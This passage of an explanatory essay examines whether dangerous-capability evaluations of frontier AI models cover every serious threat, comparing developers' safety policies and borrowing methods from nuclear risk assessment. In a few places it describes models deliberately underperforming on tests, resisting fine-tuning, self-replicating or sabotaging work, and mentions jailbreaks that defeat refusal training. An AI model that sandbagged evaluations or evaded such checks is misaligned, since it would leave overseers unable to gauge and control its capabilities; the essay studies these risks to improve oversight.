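# Showing that dangerous-capability evaluations leave no serious threat untested

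## What the argument claims and where it can fail

Companies that build large AI models run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test new models for skills that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. If a model does badly enough, the developer may conclude that it is too weak to cause the harm and release it with ordinary safeguards. This reasoning is called an inability argument. A low score supports it only if no substantial threat went untested and the tests would have revealed the skill if the model had it. The part of the argument that has to establish both conditions is called the sufficiency argument.

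A threat model specifies who could cause harm, by what route, which skill they would need from the AI model, and what harm would result. "Terrorists misuse AI" is too vague to test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a narrower threat in its catastrophic-risk policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The policy considers people who want a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and have a basic technical background (roughly an undergraduate science degree), funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise. For this threat, Anthropic set a capability threshold, which is a level of ability fixed in advance at which it would need stronger safeguards. A model reaches the threshold when it can significantly help such people beyond what they could manage with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that this comparison is hard to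 make in practice.

No developer can responsibly check this by having someone build the weapon, so testers use proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable substitutes for the dangerous task. A typical proxy is a set of questions on the relevant biology. The main concern with such tests is a false negative, a result suggesting that the model lacks a skill it has. A false positive is the opposite error.

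### An argument for weak models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace the method to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where firms once demonstrated safety by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules gave firms no reason to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. A safety case requires the firm to do that examination, and the system is assumed to be unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly rate them as effective.

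*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make that its AI is safe into four families, and illustrates them with a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), he is in jail (control), he does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm vouches for the arrangements (deference). Inability is the most sweeping of these claims because it has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction on it.

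Clymer and colleagues also set out the argument's steps. First, a red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the strategies by which users or the model itself could cause unacceptable outcomes. It then designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies. The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning, which here means further training on worked examples of the tasks. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever skill the model has. The model stays incapable for as long as it is in use, although users may modify it and it may learn. Finally, the red team is about as good at finding strategies as real attackers and the model are. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors", so the developer has to argue that its red team is competitive with the people it worries about, rather than that its list is complete.

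The argument includes steps on fine-tuning because it is much harder to prove that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. A tester can prove that a model has a capability by getting it to succeed at a range of proxy tasks, but proving that it lacks one requires ruling out every better prompt and set of tools, as well as the possibility that the model is deliberately holding back. Clymer and colleagues regarded fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the best available check, but gave four ways it could mislead: the model might be able to do the task by a method absent from the demonstrations, the training run might go wrong, the examples might be too few or too alike, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. They judged that researchers did not yet understand the assumptions behind the method well.

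On their own scales, arguments from dangerous-capability evaluations rate as strong for the confidence they can give and fairly strong for practicality, but weak for scalability. They scale poorly because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would very likely have some of the skills on any list of dangerous capabilities, such as making enough money online to keep copies of itself running. Seven months later, Buhl and colleagues similarly argued that early safety cases would probably rest on inability, but that later ones could not because models would cross the thresholds. They added that the alternatives lacked well-established methods. This gives developers a motive to keep relying on the inability argument after it stops holding.

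### Anthropic's four criteria

Section 3.2 of version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is probably the fullest statement of the argument by a developer. That version was in force from 14 May 2025 until February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it with Risk Reports and a set of industry-wide recommendations. Under version 2.2, every model had to meet a default package of safeguards, the ASL-2 Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level), and a stronger package, ASL-3, applied above certain thresholds. Anthropic had to do a full assessment when a model represented a fourfold increase in effective compute (raw computation combined with algorithmic improvement), or when six months of new techniques for getting more out of models had accumulated. It then had to make a four-part case that the model was unlikely to reach any relevant threshold, barring surprising advances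 in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use.

Threat model mapping came first. For each threshold, Anthropic undertook to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models, each with its actors, attack pathway, harm and bottleneck skill (a skill without which a given actor cannot complete a given route), and that no threat model exists "that we are not evaluating that represents a substantial amount of risk". Compiling a good list is ordinary expert work, but showing that it omits nothing substantial is more unusual, because testing the listed threats gives no direct evidence about unlisted ones. Since the wording covers any threat Anthropic is not "evaluating", a substantial threat that it had listed but not tested would breach the undertaking, as would one that nobody had thought of. The word "substantial" makes the undertaking weaker.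 Anthropic gave no figure for it, and the wording applies to each threat model separately, so many small untested risks could add up to a serious one without breaching it.

The evaluations criterion required tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and an explanation of why the tests came out as they did. It also required a check, at the time of testing, that the results were "attributable to the model's capabilities rather than issues with the test design". A model can get the same low score on a hacking exercise because it cannot hack or because the target server was down. Anthropic was also to include any findings from outside testers on the model or similar ones.

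For automated AI research, the company used a shortcut. It would rule out that a model had reached the threshold if the model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This is sensible as long as a model must be able to do those tasks before it can automate research, so this part of the case rested on that assumption.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic had to demonstrate that its researchers, with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers, could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. They had to assume that attackers might steal the model or find jailbreaks, prompts that defeat its training to refuse. They therefore had to test versions without that training, since a refusal can be mistaken for inability. They also had to consider what an attacker could gain from expert prompting, further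 training and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. At a minimum, Anthropic promised basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and seldom refuse.

The forecasting criterion was by far the least rigorous. It asked for informal forecasts of how much the scores would rise with better elicitation and further training before the next full round of tests. The whole argument concerned what a model might be able to do in other people's hands over the following months, so much of it depended on these forecasts. Anthropic said they were very difficult to make and called them open research questions.

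Both demands quoted above appear in the same words in version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), effective 15 October 2024, and very probably originated there. The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) relied on tests named in advance. For instance, a model counted as showing early signs of being able to replicate on its own if it succeeded at 50 per cent of listed tasks. Anthropic explained in the changelog to version 2.0 that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", and that it now required an affirmative case that the model was far enough from the thresholds. In the same revision it dropped other fixed quantities, including a sixfold safety margin, saying that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

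The change made the policy harder for outsiders to check. An outsider can verify whether a model passed half of a published list of tasks, but someone has to judge whether a case is compelling. However, a model can fail every task on a fixed list and still be dangerous in a way the list's compilers never considered. Under the first policy, that possibility was a flaw in the list. After October 2024, Anthropic had to argue against it each time, and the sufficiency argument became an explicit part of the company's obligations.

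### What follows if the case cannot be made

Under Version 2.2, if Anthropic could not make the required showing, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would then apply the ASL-3 safeguards and run a second assessment to confirm that the model did not need the stronger ASL-4 package. Anthropic wrote that there could be a substantial period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

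The policy did not define "compelling", so the rule's strictness depended on the people applying it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough. If they chose to deploy, they then shared the decision with the board and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On high-stakes questions, they would "likely" seek internal and external comment before deciding. Both decision-makers worked for the company whose product was awaiting deployment. To address this general problem, Clymer and colleagues had suggested that a competent group of third-party experts write an opposing "risk case" and that whoever decides read both cases.

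The developer bears the burden of proof because missing a dangerous model does far more harm than raising a false alarm. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being past the threshold. Let *M* be the net harm that stronger safeguards would avert if it is, and *A* the loss from installing them unnecessarily if it is not. Keeping the ordinary safeguards has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, and upgrading has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *A*. Upgrading is better whenever *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *M*). If *M* is 99 times *A* (an invented figure, for illustration), the developer should upgrade as soon as the probability exceeds 1 per cent. A test that leaves a 5 per cent chance of a hidden skill would then fall far short of justifying ordinary safeguards, though most research would accept that much uncertainty.

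Real values of *M* are uncertain, but Anthropic had in mind events that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A miss is also harder to reverse than a false alarm. The developer can correct a false alarm by testing further and relaxing the safeguards, but after a miss, thieves may already have the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which nobody can recall. A miss also tends to end the inquiry, because under the 2025 policy a model that had passed might not get another full assessment for six months.

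False alarms lead to stronger safeguards than a model needs, which can block legitimate work and take up effort that could go to riskier systems. Anthropic gave proportionality as a principle of its policy for this reason. And if the standard of proof is so high that no capable model can meet it, every capable model counts as past the threshold, and the evaluations can't be used to tell which ones are dangerous.

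### The assumptions underneath

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. They named three for evaluations of an existing model. The first is that the developer has considered every relevant route to harm. The second is that the proxy tasks are valid, meaning success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If a model could do the dangerous task another way, failure at the proxy proves little. The third is that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability, since weak elicitation produces false negatives.

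Barnett and Thiergart thought all three assumptions, about proxies, elicitation and routes to harm, might be defensible where the danger is a human misusing the model. The evaluators then have to match only what attackers could find and do, and they can give themselves an advantage, for example by working with a version that has no safety training while the public gets monitored access. Even this is hard when the attackers are well-resourced states. Where the danger is a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart did not see how anyone could currently justify the assumptions about proxies and elicitation, and they expected the one about routes to harm to be substantially harder to defend. The evaluators have no human attacker to measure against, and the model might notice a route that people have overlooked, take one that does not require the skill the proxy measures, or underperform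 on purpose. To exclude these possibilities, they need to elicit performance close to the true limit of the model's ability, and they have no independent way of knowing where that limit is.

Conclusions about future models need more. Here Barnett and Thiergart listed seven assumptions, and three of them repeat the ones above for routes and skills that do not exist yet. The other four concern prediction:

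- the warning-sign skills really are prerequisites for the dangerous ones;
- enough extra computation separates the two for a tester to catch the warning in time;
- developers track everything that raises ability, including data quality and algorithms as well as computation;
- forecasts made from all this are accurate.

They judged that, at the time, nobody could rigorously justify the first two. Anthropic's shortcut for AI research depends on the first, and its forecasting criterion depends on most of the rest.

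Neither Barnett and Thiergart's list, which they described as non-exhaustive, nor the steps that Clymer and colleagues set out have a separate entry for a broken test. A valid proxy, run on a well-elicited model, will still give a false negative if the grading script rejects correct answers. This could be classed as a problem of proxy validity, but it needs a different remedy, because domain experts judge whether a proxy is the right one, while somebody has to read the logs to find out whether it ran properly. Anthropic's demand for a check on test design fills this gap.

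With that addition, the argument about a model as it stands today depends on four claims all being true: the list is complete, the tests cover everything on it, the tests would detect the skill if the model had it, and the model showed its full ability when tested.

The argument fails if any one link fails, however strong the others are. A developer that is 90 per cent sure of each link, with independent doubts, should be only about 66 per cent sure of all four. To be 95 per cent sure overall, it would need to be nearly 99 per cent sure of each. In practice, the doubts are seldom independent. A team that misunderstands how an attack works will probably leave routes off its list and also pick poor proxies for the routes it includes. If a link fails, the model may well still lack the skill, but the developer no longer has grounds for claiming so.

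These writers disagree about what should happen at that point. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed development to continue under stronger safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart proposed that developers publish their assumptions for review by outside experts, and that regulators halt development if the justifications fall short. For high-risk systems, they wanted the assumptions to hold with very high probability. Combined with their own conclusion about models that act autonomously, that rule leaves little room for building such systems until the science improves.

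## How developers decide which threats to test for

A developer has to list possible threats before anyone can ask whether its tests cover every serious one. It then discards those it considers too mild, too unlikely, too hard to test or not dependent enough on AI, so it knows about many of the threats it does not test.

### Generating the candidates

Changing any one of a threat model's four parts (actor, route, bottleneck skill and harm) produces a new candidate threat. Developers can start with an actor, such as a lone amateur, a well-funded group, a state or the AI model itself, and list the steps that actor would have to take to cause a given harm. They then ask which step the actor would fail at without help, because a test should measure the skill needed there.

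What holds an attacker back depends heavily on who the attacker is. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, includes two threats involving chemical and biological weapons. In one, people with a basic technical background make a weapon of a known kind. In the other, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes develops a new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. The team already has most of the skills that the amateurs lack, but only a few hundred specialists in the world have the remaining expertise it needs. A model becomes dangerous in the team's hands when it can stand in for one of those specialists. Testers can use questions about basic laboratory work for the threat from amateurs, but for the team they need questions hard enough to separate a competent PhD from a world-leading specialist.

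Even a coarse breakdown of threats produces more candidates than developers keep. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reproduces Meta's list for chemical and biological weapons. Meta divided actors into less skilled and highly skilled, and weapons into three kinds: known weapons of medium impact, high-impact weapons equivalent to known agents, and high-impact weapons with new properties. It listed only three of the six possible combinations: less skilled actors with medium-impact weapons, and highly skilled actors with each of the two high-impact kinds.

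Meta probably left out skilled actors with medium-impact weapons because such actors can already make these weapons without AI. Its omission of less skilled actors with high-impact weapons is easier to dispute, since Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, listed a threat in which a non-expert makes a viable pandemic agent with a model's help. Meta almost certainly considered this possibility. It probably judged that such people would fail even with a model's help, or expected tests for its other scenarios to identify any model good enough to help them.

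### Cutting the list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about how the company cuts its list. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures for every deployment the framework covers, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
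- severe: the harm would be death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that actor or at that cost, using existing tools such as those of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could prevent it.

Suppose the candidate threat is that a small group with basic scientific training uses a model to make a known biological agent. OpenAI divides the pathway to such an attack into five stages, from ideation to release, and testers can write questions about each stage. A successful attack could kill thousands of people, and this harm could not be undone. The group could not have managed it with the tools of 2021. The threat therefore meets the criteria, and OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability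 at this point.

If an expert who could already make the agent replaces the group, the pathway and the harm are the same, but the outcome is no longer net new unless the model makes the attack much cheaper or larger. OpenAI's o1-preview is a real example. According to METR, OpenAI found that the model could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats, and rated it as medium risk. OpenAI then removed the medium level from the 2025 framework, explaining that the level had played no part in how the company operated. The tests detected a relevant skill, but it fell below the level at which OpenAI would act.

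Developers can set each filter loosely or strictly. OpenAI uses two severity thresholds. The lower one is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Anthropic gives no figure and describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that killed a few hundred people would meet OpenAI's lower threshold, but not its higher one or Anthropic's.

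OpenAI's plausibility criterion is easier to meet because it requires a pathway but sets no minimum probability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more selective. It bases its capability thresholds on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, so the company can leave out a path that it foresees but considers minor.

How much a model adds depends on the baseline. If a developer compared each new model with the AI already on the market, each might add too little to count, even though together they could enable amateurs to build a weapon. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic does something similar for the threat from well-funded teams, using as its baseline a hypothetical world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Google DeepMind considers other companies' models later, when it decides whether the risk that remains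 after safeguards is acceptable.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can be measured. This requirement has a practical justification, because a threshold that nobody can measure will not trigger any safeguards. But how dangerous a threat is doesn't depend on whether it can be measured, so a capability could be plausible, severe and new and still stay off the tracked list because nobody had built a good test. OpenAI partly addresses this through its Research Categories, which are capabilities that fail one or more of the tracking criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It commits to developing threat models and tests for them, and may later move them to the tracked list.

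### The rules in force

OpenAI's five criteria may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels.

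Google DeepMind's current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. The company considers a wide range of risks, drawing on its own classifications, internal experts and outside research, and has settled on four domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation;
- machine-learning research together with misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

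It sets the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in each domain. In April it added a lower tier for risks that are significant but less than severe, though only for CBRN weapons and for machine-learning research and misalignment.

A model that reaches none of these levels counts as an acceptable risk because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to a serious threat. This reasoning holds only if the four domains contain all the serious threats, which Google DeepMind does not claim. The company describes them as the domains where, based on early research, such risks "may be most likely to arise", and says it continues to look for others.

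Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to give in each one the criteria by which it chose its threat models. The policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's five criteria, but it requires each report to cover at least four threats: the two weapons threats described above, sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development in key fields. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to argue that it had left no substantial threat untested. Anthropic now has to explain how it made its selection, which is a weaker obligation but gives outsiders something definite to criticise. The policy requires outside review of the reasoning only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits important information, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a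 review.

In Europe, developers have less freedom to choose. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, according to a statement by the drafting chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. Signatories have to assess four named risks, which are CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also compile a list of other risks from broad types, including risks to public health, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation. This range is much wider than that of any of the three companies' own policies. Providers must repeat the process until every risk they have identified is at an acceptable level, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

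OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure it. By contrast, a signatory to the Code has to identify the risk first and then, in the wording METR quotes, define measurable tiers for it, including at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory therefore can't leave a risk off its list just because the risk is hard to measure.

In practice, the search for further risks may add little. OpenAI's framework for complying with the Code covers only the four risks the Code names. OpenAI may have searched carefully and found no others, or it may not have looked beyond those four.

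### What the lists leave out

The companies openly acknowledge several omissions, though their reasons vary in detail.

| Policy | What it leaves out | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Persuasion | Not yet well enough understood |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | A threshold for cyber operations | The subject was under continuing assessment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Tests of automated research outside AI, such as energy, robotics and weapons | AI research is easier to assess, suits current models and could hasten the other threats |
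| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Persuasion | Does not fit the criteria; many of the problems need society-wide solutions |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Nuclear and radiological weapons (research only) | Physical barriers; full study requires classified information |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Long-range autonomy and self-replication (research only) | Threat models are not mature enough |
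| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A developed method for assessing manipulation before release | Monitoring after release may work better |

OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked categories in April 2025 without naming the criterion it failed. The remark about society-wide solutions suggests that OpenAI was thinking of harm that builds up gradually, which would not count as instantaneous. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts welcomed the revised framework's clearer risk categories and greater emphasis on autonomous replication, while others had concerns about the revision. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

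The EU Code then put manipulation back on OpenAI's list. The company's compliance framework describes three capability tiers for each of the other named risks but none for manipulation, which appears to fall short of the Code's requirement for measurable tiers. OpenAI says that its approach is still exploratory. Google DeepMind has set a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, which weakens the argument that measuring it is too difficult to attempt, though it does not prove that anyone can measure it well. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's table list biological weapons in some form, but only those of Google DeepMind and the chip maker NVIDIA list manipulation or persuasion.

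Such a table can be misleading about cyberattacks. METR counts cyber operations among the threats that Anthropic's version 2.2 covered, although that policy had no cyber threshold for a model to cross. The four threats in version 3.4 don't include cyberattacks, or the nuclear and radiological weapons that version 2.2 included. The policy gives only a general reason, that it concentrates on the catastrophic risks Anthropic prioritises most. The four threats are a minimum, so Anthropic can still assess cyberattacks in its Risk Reports. But cybersecurity is the field in which OpenAI first designated a model as Critical, so its absence from Anthropic's minimum list deserves a specific explanation.

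### Why a threat goes untested

A threat can go untested because the developer judged it unlikely, because nobody knew how to measure it, or because nobody thought of it. The developer needs a different justification in each case.

A developer that leaves out a threat as unlikely needs evidence about the actors and the obstacles they face. OpenAI's case on nuclear weapons relies partly on how hard it is to get fissile material and specialised equipment. Those remain hard to get even as models improve at physics, so the argument should remain sound for a terrorist group. It is weaker for a state that already has the material but lacks expertise. Expertise is also what an improving model is most likely to supply, so a judgement based on its scarcity needs regular review. A decision to discard a threat because the model adds too little needs the same review, since it applies to a particular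 actor and model and may not hold for a different actor or a newer model.

The fact that a threat is hard to measure isn't evidence that it is small. OpenAI also argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This explains why the company lacks an adequate test, but it gives no reason to think that its models would do poorly on one. People with access to the classified information might be able to run the test, and OpenAI says it will work with national security officials on how to assess the risk. A developer should also check whether another company or a government has already found a method. Under the Code published by the European Commission (2025), signatories will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

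If no good test exists anywhere, the developer has to rely on something other than the model's inability. For example, OpenAI's framework allows it to assume a conservative upper bound on a model's true score if the model might be underperforming on purpose. The framework also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches the High level in any tracked category, even though the framework has no threshold for long-range autonomy. Monitoring manipulation after release is a weaker substitute, because it can reveal misuse already happening on the developer's own service but can't detect anything done with a stolen copy of the model. A developer using such measures may still have a good safety case, but it can't claim to have shown that the model lacks the skill.

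Anthropic's decision to test only AI research has a better defence. If models will automate AI research before other fields, a model that cannot automate it probably cannot automate weapons research either, so one test covers several threats. But a model trained heavily on engineering data might become dangerous in weapons development while remaining mediocre at AI research, and Anthropic's tests would miss it.

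Failing to test for a threat is harder to justify when nobody thought of it, because the developer never made a decision that it could explain. The developer cannot produce evidence that the threat is unlikely or describe a substitute for the missing test. It can only offer evidence about its search for threats: who looked, what methods they used, and how often similar searches have missed something important.

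## Arguing that no serious threat is missing from the list

Someone may think of another threat however long the list is, so a developer who claims that the list is complete needs an argument that also covers threats nobody has named. The developer can test only the easiest threats, rule out a skill that many threats share, divide up every logical possibility, compare lists made by separate teams, or search a model for abilities nobody expected. Each approach depends on an assumption that could be false.

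More basically, developers also lack good tests for many of the threats they have already listed. *The Evals Gap* (2024), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, describes a gap between the evaluations that rigorous safety claims would need and those that exist. It reported a consensus among the developers, government bodies and academics Apollo dealt with that existing tests covered only a few of the threat scenarios in each field and amounted to spot checks. Apollo drew this from informal conversations, so it is weak evidence about how good coverage is today. Apollo's explanation for the gap is probably still sound. A small research team may need several months to build one good set of tests, and every new ability gives a model more uses for the tests to cover. Developers therefore also have a practical reason to look for tests that cover several threats at once.

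### Testing the easiest threats

An argument from dominance shows that one test can cover several threats. If one threat requires every skill that another does, and some more besides, a model that lacks a skill needed for the easier threat can't manage the harder one either. For example, making a known pathogen is easier than designing a new one and then making it. If a model can't help someone make a known pathogen, the developer doesn't need a separate test for designing and making a new one, or for any other plan that involves making a pathogen, including plans nobody has thought of.

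Nuclear engineers use a similar shortcut, which Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) describe in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Modelling every event that could start an accident would be unmanageable, so analysts sort the events into groups and give each group characteristics at least as bad as those of any member. They can do this because they have physical quantities to compare. When they model an operator's response, for instance, they typically assume the shortest time that might be available to the operator.

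Nobody has a comparable scale for how hard each threat is for an AI model, and the order of difficulty may change with the attacker. An expert who can already make a pathogen needs different help than an amateur does. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, could help experts plan, although it fell short of the threshold for helping amateurs. A developer that tested only amateurs attempting a known weapon, because that looked like the least ambitious attack, would have missed that the model could help experts.

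A model may also be able to enable the same harm through entirely different sets of skills. Collman, Rogero and Brewer give the example of engineered pathogens in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that a model could help someone develop a pathogen through deep practical knowledge of biology, a strong ability to learn new skills, or skill at long-term planning and delegation. If they are right, a model that fails a test of biological knowledge may still be dangerous because of its planning ability.

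Dominance is therefore most convincing when two threats share the same attacker and route, and the harder one adds a step. It gives no assurance about other kinds of threat.

### Ruling out a skill that many threats need

A developer can cover more threats by testing for a general skill. If every threat in a class requires that skill and the model lacks it, the developer can rule out the whole class, including threats that nobody has described. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy sets a checkpoint at the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model lacked this ability, Anthropic would treat it as below both its thresholds for automated AI research, which are the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company and the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically.

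The checkpoint was useful beyond AI research. Anthropic said it might also give warning of autonomous replication, in which a model keeps copies of itself running. Almost any plan that has a model work alone on a long technical problem would seem to need a similar skill. But many dangerous uses don't involve such work. A model can explain a laboratory procedure to a would-be poisoner in ten minutes, and failing an eight-hour software task doesn't show that it would do this badly, or that it would be bad at persuasion.

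Even for long technical work, the skill may be less necessary than it seems. A human could divide an eight-hour job into short pieces and check each one before giving the model the next. A group of agents (copies of a model that act through software tools) might share the work and correct one another's mistakes. A test of one agent working alone on one task would then understate what the model can help achieve. To defend the checkpoint, a developer would also have to test these arrangements or explain why they wouldn't help.

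Reaching the checkpoint did not trigger the full safeguards. Anthropic promised that by then it would aim to have its ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, publish an update, and begin testing for the research thresholds themselves and "any additional risks". Under the 2023 policy, early signs of autonomous replication were enough to put a model in ASL-3. In a comment beneath the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a reader complained that Anthropic had downgraded these signs to a checkpoint without explaining why. A developer that responds to a general skill by running more specific tests depends on having a complete list of the threats that the skill makes possible, which it would not need if it treated any model with the skill as dangerous.

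The argument also stops working as models improve. By METR's measurements, leading models could complete tasks that take people more than eight hours about half the time by early 2026. Once a model has the general skill, the checkpoint can't rule out any threat, and every threat it used to cover, listed or not, needs another argument.

### Dividing up every possibility

Engineers often look for causes by working backwards from an accident. In a fault tree, they put the accident at the top, ask what could directly cause it, and then ask the same of each cause. They mark whether several causes must occur together or any one is enough. This method makes gaps easier to notice because engineers answer a definite question at each level.

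Dividing threats into a tree of categories can produce a list that is complete by logic. For example, either a person directs the model in an attack or no person does. But the categories have to become concrete before anyone can test them. An attacker might buy a pathogen, steal it or make it, and these branches cover every route only if the tree also has a branch for getting it some other way, which nobody can write a test for.

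The residual branch is still worth including. The total probability of harm is at most the sum of the probabilities of the listed routes and the residual, so leaving out the residual amounts to setting its probability to zero. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) gives this as the reason risk models systematically underestimate the chance of accidents such as the loss of a spacecraft's crew. The models include only known causes, which can be a small fraction of all causes when a system is new.

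Suppose a developer puts the yearly risk from its listed threats at 0.1 per cent. If the list accounts for half of the true risk, the total is 0.2 per cent, and if it accounts for a tenth, the total is 1 per cent. The developer's conclusion depends on that fraction, which it can estimate only from how often past accidents came from causes outside the list. There is no record of AI catastrophes, so it would have to rely on lesser incidents, which may have different causes.

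Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommended MITRE ATT&CK, an established catalogue of techniques that computer attackers use, for mapping how someone might steal a model's weights. Even a good catalogue of past attacks leaves out new kinds of attack, and developers have no catalogue based on comparable experience for the catastrophes that a model might cause.

### How nuclear regulators treat missing causes

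Nuclear regulators call this problem completeness uncertainty. A probabilistic risk assessment of a power plant models the sequences of events that could damage the reactor and estimates how often they would occur. Completeness uncertainty is the doubt that remains about causes outside the model, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission divides it into known and unknown gaps.

Analysts may omit a known cause because no method exists for modelling it, because they lack the resources, or because they think its contribution is negligible. The risk models for some plants, for example, omit earthquakes or accidents that occur while the reactor is shut down. Risk models also typically leave out the effects of ageing and of how the plant's organisation works. Other causes are missing because nobody has recognised them.

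When a nuclear plant's operator asks the NRC to approve a change but the plant's risk model has a known gap, the operator can extend the model, narrow the change so that the gap no longer matters, or show that whatever the model leaves out is insignificant. Sometimes a plain argument is enough to show this. For example, a plant in the middle of a desert can ignore avalanches. Otherwise the operator may use a bounding analysis, which shows that even the worst credible outcome, given its severity and likelihood, would have a negligible effect on the plant's risk. If the operator doesn't adequately justify an omission, the NRC will probably reject the application.

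By that standard, several of the omissions that developers admit to are only partly explained. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy left out persuasion because the company did not yet understand it well enough. A nuclear operator that gave this reason would still have to bound the risk or restrict its plans. Collman and colleagues likewise don't accept a lack of understanding as grounds for leaving persuasion out, though they would accept a well-supported claim that the risk of catastrophe from extremely persuasive AI is below some stated percentage. They also regard persuasion as a counter-example to Anthropic's commitment that no untested threat carried substantial risk. At the least, Anthropic left it out without arguing that the risk was small.

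Bounding can't deal with unknown gaps because there is nothing specific to analyse. The NRC handles these with other methods, such as safety margins. A containment building that is stronger than the calculations require gives some protection against excess pressure from any cause, including one the engineers failed to imagine. Margins on AI tests extend less easily to unforeseen threats. A score far below the dangerous level in biology is reassuring about biological threats but not about an unlisted threat that needs no biology. Closer equivalents are protections that work without anyone knowing the threat in advance, such as isolating a model from outside networks or releasing it first to a small number of users. These can make a system safer, but a developer that depends on them is no longer arguing only from what the model can't do.

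### Comparing lists from separate teams

Capture–recapture can estimate how many threats a search has missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch carry marks.

Suppose two teams draw up lists without consulting each other. The first finds 20 threats, the second finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 15 threats, or 80 per cent. If the second list is a fair sample of all threats, the first team has probably found about 80 per cent of the total as well. The estimated total is therefore 20 / 0.8, or equivalently:

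*N* ≈ (20 × 15) / 12 = 25

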